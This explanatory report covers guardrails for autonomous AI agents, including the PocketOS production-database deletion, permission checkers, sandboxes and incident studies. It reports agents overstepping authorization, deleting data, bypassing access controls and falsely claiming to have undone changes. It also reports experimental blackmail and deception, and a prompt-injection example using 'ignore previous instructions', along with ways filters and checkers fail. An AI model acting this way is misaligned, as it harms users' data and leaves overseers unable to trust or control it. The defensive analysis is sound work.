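# Guardrails for autonomous AI agents: preventing data deletion, biased decisions and runaway loops

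## What agents do and where guardrails attach

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action, until it stops or is stopped. Unlike a chatbot, which gives an answer for a person to act on, an agent edits the file, sends the email or changes the customer record itself, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an extreme case.

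Guardrails are controls that people place around an agent, outside the model's own judgement, to block, limit, check or reverse what it does. Examples include file permissions and a second model that reviews each command before it runs. The harms they address are mostly mundane: deleted or overwritten data, private information sent to the wrong person, decisions about job applicants based on something irrelevant, and loops that use up time and money without finishing anything.

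### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, goes through for any request. Suppose a user asks such an agent to clean up old files in a project folder.

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
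2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns text. This is either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the model names the command-line tool and supplies a command that lists the files with their dates.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the command's output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
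5. The model, with the file list now in its prompt, returns a second tool call, this time to delete everything that nobody has changed for a year. The harness runs that too, unless a control prevents it.
6. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it, such as "I removed 40 old files." Control then passes back to the user.

The model produces text, and the harness acts on any text that has the form of a tool call. Because the model never touches a file itself, a guardrail can intervene before the harness executes the call.

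Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a reply. The basic loop ends only when the model writes a closing message, and that message may be wrong about what happened. The prompt also grows with every step. When it passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

People use the word "agent" loosely. Bolin applies it to the harness, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. Safety questions concern the model and the harness together, since neither can delete anything alone.

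### Where a control can act

Guardrails can first be added before the loop starts, when someone decides what the agent can access. If the harness can write only to the project folder, a bad deletion command cannot damage anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that passwords and access keys cannot leak from the agent's isolated environment if they never enter it, whatever the agent does.

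A second control can act on what the agent reads. A scanner can examine file contents, web pages and emails before they enter the prompt as tool results. Another control can act between a tool call and its execution. The harness can refuse the call, ask a person, or pass it to a permission checker, a model or program that decides in the person's place. In the clean-up example, this is the last chance to notice that the "old" files include the only copy of last year's accounts.

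Some controls make the agent's actions reversible. For example, a backup or version history lets the user restore files that the agent wrongly deleted. The harness can also limit how long the agent runs by capping its steps, running time, spending or refused tool calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic combined several of these controls in its coding agent. A scanner attaches a warning to suspicious tool results. A checker reviews risky tool calls, but edits inside the project folder skip this check because the user can review them through version control. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the model and escalates to a person.

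Unlike all of these, training and written instructions only change what the model is likely to write, so they sometimes fail. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. If the harness had lacked permission to write to that file, the edit would have failed no matter what the model wrote.

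A permission checker that is itself a language model shares some of this weakness. As Anthropic puts it, "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate." The checker's advantage is that it judges the action separately from the model that proposed it.

A guardrail also covers only the actions that pass through it. Codex isolates commands run through its own command-line tool, but Bolin points out that third-party tools run outside that isolated environment and have to enforce their own limits. The prompt describes the isolation rules but does not enforce them.

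### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic gives four reasons for dangerous actions in its post on auto mode.

The agent may understand the user's goal and work towards it, but go further than the user would approve. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving, but they fall outside the authorization scope, the set of objects and operations that the user has permitted for the task.

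An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect, such as by treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague. Such mistakes are hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic describes an earlier branch deletion as a misinterpreted instruction and, in the next sentence, as the result of overeagerness.

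The third cause is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The loop makes this possible because the harness puts tool results into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email says to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address, which a vulnerable model might do. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the model or the harness.

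Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. For example, an agent might delete a log because its contents could lead the developers to replace the agent. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode post that it did not currently see this in practice. There is experimental evidence that models are capable of such conduct. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites work by Lynch and colleagues that demonstrated blackmail and deception. In four incidents during security tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found recklessness in these incidents but no goals beyond the assigned task.

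Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases, but a detector that looks for a particular cause can miss some of them. A scanner for planted instructions would not have prevented the branch deletions, because nobody had planted any, and neither would a check for hostile intent, because there was none.

### Miss rate and false-block rate

Any control that checks actions can allow an action it should block or block one the user has permitted, and these two errors have separate rates.

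Miss rate = harmful actions allowed ÷ all harmful actions proposed

False-block rate = permitted actions blocked ÷ all permitted actions proposed

Engineers also call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Lowering one tends to raise the other. A checker might, for example, give each proposed action a suspicion score and block everything above a cutoff. The scores of harmful and permitted actions overlap, because the same command to delete a folder may be what one user asked for and harmful to another. Lowering the cutoff therefore catches more harmful actions but also blocks more permitted ones. To improve both rates at once, the checker has to get better at telling harmful actions from permitted ones, for example by taking into account what the user asked for.

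Auto mode first runs each risky action through a fast filter that is instructed to block when in doubt. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter flags.

| Checker | False-block rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real cases of exceeding the request | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

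The slower stage can only release actions that the filter has stopped, so adding it can reduce false blocks but not misses. The 17% is a rough figure, since with 52 cases a single action moves the rate by about two percentage points. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the checker caught 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled experiment, a miss rate of 11%, though on a different set of commands.

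Anthropic accepted more misses because harmful actions are rare and interruptions add up. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tool calls are harmful. At the rates above, the fast filter alone would stop about 9 of them, along with roughly 850 permitted calls. Both stages together would stop about 8, along with 40 permitted calls. Even then, about five of every six blocked calls would be legitimate. Claude Code also has a setting that removes all permission checks, and users who are interrupted 850 times have a reason to choose it.

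### What the public record contains

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest collection of agent failures so far. Its 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. They were drawn from incident databases, security advisories, news reports and court records, and duplicates were merged. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

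The most useful distinction Kumar and colleagues draw is between realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, and demonstrated capability, in which someone showed that harm was possible. An example of realized harm is the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. Kumar and colleagues classify this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

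| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that came out through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 safety failures mean that defences against attackers cover only part of the problem. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This share depends heavily on which sources are included, and it rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest.

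The registry's figures on autonomy can mislead in the same way. Realized harm appears in 8% of records about agents that needed approval for consequential actions and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. However, only 2 of the 25 approval records describe real attacks or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. The rest are disclosures and demonstrations, which by nature almost never involve harm. The gap is therefore weak evidence for requiring approval, and Kumar and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about autonomy from it. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

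Al Hasan and Biswas studied only coding assistants, but in more detail. They started with 16,586 issues, the public fault reports that users file on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used a vote among three language models to select 789 that looked relevant, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of these as safety failures. One issue could fall into several categories.

The agent broke an explicit constraint in 221 of the issues (40.4%). Destructive operations appear in 134 (24.5%); in one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session. Agents got around access controls in 100 (18.3%). Another 86 (15.7%) involve what Al Hasan and Biswas call deception, meaning that the agent claimed without support to have done something, whether or not it meant to deceive. They rated 326 of the 547 issues high or critical in severity.

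The study contains few issues about some of the harms that guardrails address: 44 about leaked secrets, 10 about offensive or biased code and only 2 about agents stuck in a loop. These counts are weak evidence of how common the failures are, because a biased ranking can look like any other ranking and is harder to notice than a deleted project. The registry excludes audits of biased model output. It also excludes older, non-generative systems that rank people or decide who is eligible for something.

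Neither collection can be used to calculate a failure rate, because public reports give an incomplete count of failures and no count of attempts. Companies resolve many incidents privately, severe failures attract more reports than minor ones, and, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report cases where a control worked. Reports of known incidents also often lack detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for understanding agent incidents, and that details such as the user's prompt would help establish causes.

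Over 65% of the GitHub failures arose during bug fixing or system setup, and Al Hasan and Biswas infer at one point that the power to change a codebase makes a breakdown more likely. That may well be true, but the same figure would appear if developers used agents mostly for those jobs, and there is no count of attempts to rule this out. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge among their limitations that they cannot estimate the probability of failure for any task.

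Developers and operators do have counts of attempts in their logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and used a Claude model to classify them. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures cover only one company's traffic and show what agents attempted, not how often it went wrong, so they cannot supply the denominator for either collection.

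## Restricting access: permissions, credentials and sandboxes

Access controls limit in advance what an agent can reach. Security engineers design them around least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Several such limits were missing in the PocketOS deletion. The customer and the hosting company both published accounts of it, so the failure can be traced step by step.

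### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records, and it kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X on Saturday 25 April 2026, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an AI agent had deleted the company's production data the previous afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives the date as 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives it as "Friday, April 25", which cannot be right because the 25th was a Saturday.

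The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. If the software running the agent had been set to stop at login failures and hand them to a person, it would have stopped the incident at this point.

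To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that proves to Railway that a request is authorized. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. If the agent had run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the files it needed, it could not have read the token.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes in production, the live system that customers use. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and offered no way to limit a token's permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than its job required. A token limited to changing domains could not have deleted a volume.

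The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give it instructions. Railway checked the token and deleted the volume at once. When Crane later asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but it is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible confession without any record of why it acted. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway's API would have stopped the request, and so would a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself.

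Railway already delayed deletions made through its web dashboard by 48 hours as a safeguard. Its staff knew that the API had no such delay, as an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a loss on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

The volume's backups disappeared along with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. A backup stored elsewhere, under a credential the agent could not obtain, would have survived. Railway did keep offsite copies in case of hardware failure or a disaster at a data centre, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

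Reports disagree about the damage largely because they describe different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still rebuilding three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and Railway could not say whether it could recover the data. The "significant data loss" in OECD's summary matches that stage. Railway then restored the data. Mason Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this, and that it took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The harm therefore seems to have been mainly the outage and the emergency work, with little or no permanent data loss.

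Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). It also delays the deletion of backups. The delay does not cover wiping a volume, which erases its contents without deleting the volume itself. After a customer lost data in May (muckenhammer-create, *Production Data Loss*, 2026), Railway's staff replied that the 48-hour period covered deleted volumes but not wiped ones. In August, Railway's guide to database backups still warned that wiping a volume removes all of its backups.

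### Instructions and enforced limits

Crane's PocketOS project contained written safety rules against destructive actions, and Cursor gives its agents similar standing instructions. The agent received these rules only as text in its prompt, and they did not limit what the token could do.

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze declared by its user, Jason Lemkin. The agent still had permission to write to the database, so the freeze depended entirely on the model's obedience. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier state would not work, but he recovered the data anyway.

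Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with an automatic separation between development and production databases, better restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is an enforced limit because an agent with no connection to the production database cannot delete anything from it. An operator could similarly enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's write permission until the freeze ends.

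*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) set out to measure how well written rules work compared with enforced ones. Many software teams keep a rules file in each project, with instructions that coding agents read automatically. Dhuri compared agents given no file, a rules file, or a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules. The agents' usual approval prompts were off in all three conditions.

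Three agents took part: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each faced four boundaries.

- **Refused route:** the approved address rejects the agent's request, while an old address marked "do not use" would complete the job.
- **Destructive shortcut:** the agent's token does not work, a broader token sits in a file the task does not need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrator command. This is close to what happened at PocketOS.
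- **Planted instruction:** text in the project or in a reply from the service tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- **Planted package:** a project file recommends an invented software package for a job that the agent can do without it.

Each agent worked through five small projects per boundary, for 15 runs in each arm at each boundary and 180 in all. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri also placed a gate between the agent and an imitation service. The gate was a program with no model in it that checked each request against a fixed list, then blocked and logged any that were forbidden.

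| Boundary | No file, with gate: attempts | Rules file, with gate: attempts | Neutral file, no gate: requests that arrived | Neutral file, no gate: completed crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive shortcut | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Planted package (no gate in any arm) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

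With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service rejected them in 3 of those 7. When the package boundary is included, agents completed a crossing in 4 of 60 runs with the neutral file.

These figures do not show whether the rules file works. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate, but because of a script error, the gate was always on at the first three boundaries. There were three attempts without the file and two with it, which is not a meaningful difference at this sample size. The gate's record was perfect partly because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and could list it.

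The rules file, which told agents never to use a credential they had not been given for the task, may have changed one agent's behaviour. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the broad token it had found when it reached the destructive boundary. In the five runs with the file, that token never reached the service. However, in one of those runs OpenCode still sent seven requests to the destructive address, at least one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate stopped all seven.

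Agents can also apply the same rule differently. In a separate set of ordinary coding tasks, the rules file cut Codex CLI's score on Dhuri's tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex CLI applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it. The scores of the other three agents given these tasks, including Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. An operator who relies on a rules file would have to recheck its effect with each new agent, whereas a gate blocks the same requests from all of them.

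### Environments, credentials and database roles

A separate test environment lets an agent make mistakes safely, provided that nothing in it can reach production. PocketOS had a test environment, but the token worked in both test and production. The deletion request identified the volume only by a code, which did not show whether the volume held live data. The separation therefore has to cover credentials and storage as well as the program being tested.

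A credential can be limited by where it works and by what it permits. Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token that users can create in its dashboard, all defined by where they work. An account token can do anything its owner can do, anywhere in the account. A workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one environment of one project. A project token for the test environment could not have touched PocketOS's live data. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production. The documentation describes no dashboard token that permits domain changes while forbidding deletions. Crane has asked for tokens that a customer can limit by operation as well as by environment and resource.

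How long a credential lasts also matters. Users of Railway's integration server for AI tools log in through a browser, choose which projects the tool may access, and receive a token that soon expires. Because no token has to be stored in a file, an agent is less likely to find one left over from other work. But a token can still be misused before it expires, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

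Keeping credentials away from an agent is harder than it sounds. Dhuri meant to isolate the agents in an experiment about security boundaries, but the test setup accidentally left access keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. In one run, the agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key, and Dhuri revoked the keys.

Another way to restrict an agent is to give it a read-only database role, an account that can look up records but cannot add, change or delete them. This suits an agent that writes reports or investigates a fault, but not one that has to change data. It does not protect confidentiality, because the agent can still read everything the role covers. It also restricts only requests that go through the database. At PocketOS the agent deleted the disk on which the database was stored, so a read-only role would not have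 prevented the deletion.

### Tool rules, command filters and sandboxes

The other common access controls are in the harness or the operating system of the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines how these controls fail. It draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of security flaws.

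Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a working attack, and the remaining 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Among the 207 cases of harm or attack, agents overwrote data in 44%, deleted it in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Overwriting gets less attention than deletion, but replacing a file's contents with placeholder text destroys them just as thoroughly.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with 23% ending in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Users could recover easily in 31% and with considerable effort in 29%. These percentages describe reported cases, not the risk of using an agent. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

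They attributed 147 reports at least partly to a guardrail that failed. One report can count under more than one type.

| Type of failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| Rules on built-in tools did not apply to the command line | 77 |
| A command filter judged the text of a command and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox was too strict for the work, or too permissive inside its boundary | 41 |

**Rules on tools.** A harness usually has built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files. Because the harness carries out these operations itself, it can check which file each one will touch and then allow the operation, refuse it or ask the user. Rules on these tools are precise, but they don't apply to the command line, where agents do much of their work and can run almost any program. An agent may therefore still be able to use a command to change a file that the editing tool is not allowed to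 change.

Operators can remove the command line and leave only a fixed set of tools, but a coding agent then loses much of what makes it useful. Railway's integration server offers such a set. The set limits only the agents that use it, and the PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token it had found, so Abdelwahab's claim that the set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

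**Filters on command text.** A filter compares each command with a list of patterns, then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user. The six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared ranged from no default rules in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. But a command's text does not determine its effect. Different commands can have the same result, and one command can have different results depending on its inputs and the files around it. For example, a command to build a project runs whatever build script the project contains. Adding patterns catches more cases but does not remove this problem. A filter can still prevent common accidents with little effort, but it should not be the only protection for data that the user cannot replace.

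A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files, programs and network addresses a command can reach. The restriction holds however the command is written, so a sandbox is much harder to get around than a filter that checks the command's text. It would also limit what a malicious build script could do.

Choosing a sandbox's boundary is difficult because ordinary programming often needs files outside the project, such as personal settings and shared software libraries, but 42% of the cases of harm or attack involved such files. A tight sandbox can block tests and builds. The harness then typically offers to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and users who see this offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off. At the time of Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Codex CLI and Cursor switched on a sandbox by default but allowed this fallback. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot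 left users to switch one on, and OpenCode had none.

Changing a sandbox's limits during a task is also awkward. Some sandboxes fix the set of visible files when they start. Landlock, a Linux feature that Codex CLI and Cursor use, lets a running program add restrictions to itself but never remove them. This is good for security because an agent cannot persuade the program to lift them, but a user who wants to grant access to one more folder has to restart the program.

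A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. An agent allowed to edit a project can also ruin it, and if the agent has network access, it can leak any credential the user has shared with the sandbox. Users may also switch off protections that are too strict. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues conclude that fixed rules are a poor fit for agents, and they built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds changes for review and asks about unexpected access when it occurs.

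Access restrictions would still be needed even if models followed instructions better. In 56 of the 290 reports, an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long history.

### Finding permissions that a task does not need

Applying least privilege requires knowing which permissions a task needs, and often nobody knows. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding out by experiment, using a method it calls permission-minimality testing. The paper applies the method to rules files because an attacker who can edit one can make an agent request access that the user's task does not need.

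In one worked example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function in a shopping program, but the project's rules file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. An agent might do both and produce correct code, so checking the code alone would not reveal the upload.

1. A language model translates the rules file into a list of separate permissions. Here there are three: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside computer.
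2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all three, and ordinary software tests check the result.
3. The system restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and has the agent do the task again. The rules file stays the same, so the agent still sees the instruction to upload.
4. The system repeats this for each permission, always starting from the full list. A file with *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs.

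Let *A* be everything the agent can do in the full sandbox and *A*₋ₚ everything it can do once the system has removed permission *p*. Shi and colleagues call *p* unnecessary for the task if all three of these conditions hold:

- the result of the full run passes the tests;
- the result of the run without *p* passes the same tests;
- *A*₋ₚ is strictly smaller than *A*.

The last condition deals with overlapping permissions. If the agent has permission to read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run would not show whether the task needs that file. The tests must also come from outside the rules file. Otherwise an attacker could define the upload as part of the task, and a run without it would count as a failure.

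A failed run does not prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason. An operator also cannot safely remove every permission that the method finds unnecessary. If two editing programs can each do the job, the agent succeeds when one is removed but fails when both are.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 314 rules files containing attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all the files containing attacks and 3 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Each harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 to check.

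The perfect detection rate is limited evidence about other tasks and models, because every run used the same small renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires almost no access beyond editing and testing the code, so a request to send files elsewhere is clearly excessive. Publishing software or updating a live service involves legitimate network access and credentials, so an attack would be harder to distinguish from the work. A flag also shows only that the permission was unnecessary for the task tested, and a rules file that covers publishing may need network access that renaming does not. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a 3.5% false-positive rate would produce about 35 false alarms for each real attack, so a person would still have to review the flags.

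The same kind of test could apply to credentials. Crane could have tried adding a web domain with a token that lacked permission to delete volumes, and the task would presumably have succeeded. But that requires a provider that lets customers remove individual permissions, and a Railway account token carries all of its owner's permissions.

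## Approving actions one at a time: people and automated checkers

Least privilege can't prevent all damage, because an agent can do harm with permissions that its task requires. An agent that removes old files must be able to delete files, and it may delete the wrong ones. Many harnesses therefore require approval before each risky tool call runs. At first, coding agents asked the user for this approval. Since early 2026, several have offered to use an automated permission checker instead.

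### What people catch

In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most commands and file edits and waits for an answer before carrying them out. This helps only if the user reads the prompts. There can be hundreds of them in a day, and people start approving them without looking, which engineers call approval fatigue.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

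The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's permission checker, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The checker stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the checker allowed. Another 110 commands got past both. Adding the testers' reviews to the checker's would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

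Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for a developer whose own database is at risk. The experiment also measured only misses, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-block rate. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it.

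Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

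Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 290 reports of agents misusing files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically. In 31 the user approved a prompt that did not reveal what the command would do, so more attention would not have helped much.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

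### Asking about plans

Users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people consider a question carefully when it is rare and concerns something they know about, such as what they wanted done.

The comparison does not show that users spot dangers in plans, because many rejections may be requests for a different approach. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, a user who declines a plan can tell the agent what to change. Still, a 39% rejection rate makes it unlikely that users are approving plans by reflex.

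*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in real products show one raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information. Written plans and previews of file changes give more. Some agents, including Devin, ask the user to approve the plan instead of each step. Agents can also ask less often if commands run freely inside a sandbox, which Anthropic reports cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

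A good time to ask a person for approval is before work starts, about the goal and the objects involved, and again before any step that can't be reversed. The individual commands also need checking, because approving a plan does not guarantee that each command will follow it. For example, a plan to remove old test data can be sensible, but the command that carries it out can still name the wrong folder.

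### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default for interactive terminal sessions. When the agent proposes a tool call, Claude Code follows a fixed series of steps.

1. The harness applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written. A rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode. A narrow rule that permits one, such as running a project's tests, lets it through. Auto mode sets aside permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the checker.
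2. The harness allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. It makes exceptions for certain protected files.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the checker's fast filter, and the slower second stage reviews whatever the filter flags.
4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the harness sends the agent a refusal in place of the tool's output. The original version gave a reason and told the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block.
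5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The last step works only if a user is available to respond. In March, Claude Code ended a non-interactive run when the run reached either limit. According to the November documentation, if a run has no way to prompt anyone, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. Operators can therefore no longer rely on repeated refusals to stop an unattended agent.

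Anthropic gives the checker only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the project's standing instructions. It withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that a branch was its own. It withholds tool output to keep instructions planted in files and web pages from reaching the checker.

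The restriction sometimes hides information the checker needs. If an agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output, the checker did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the checker had the fewest misses but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

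Under the checker's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which the checker treats as a reason to block an action. It rereads those limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long history. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must stay in force.

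OpenAI's Codex instead uses a separate agent that reviews only its requests to cross the boundary of its sandbox, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Most commands inside the sandbox run without review. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. As with human reviewers, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviews are any good.

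### How often the checker is wrong

In Anthropic's March tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. These cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

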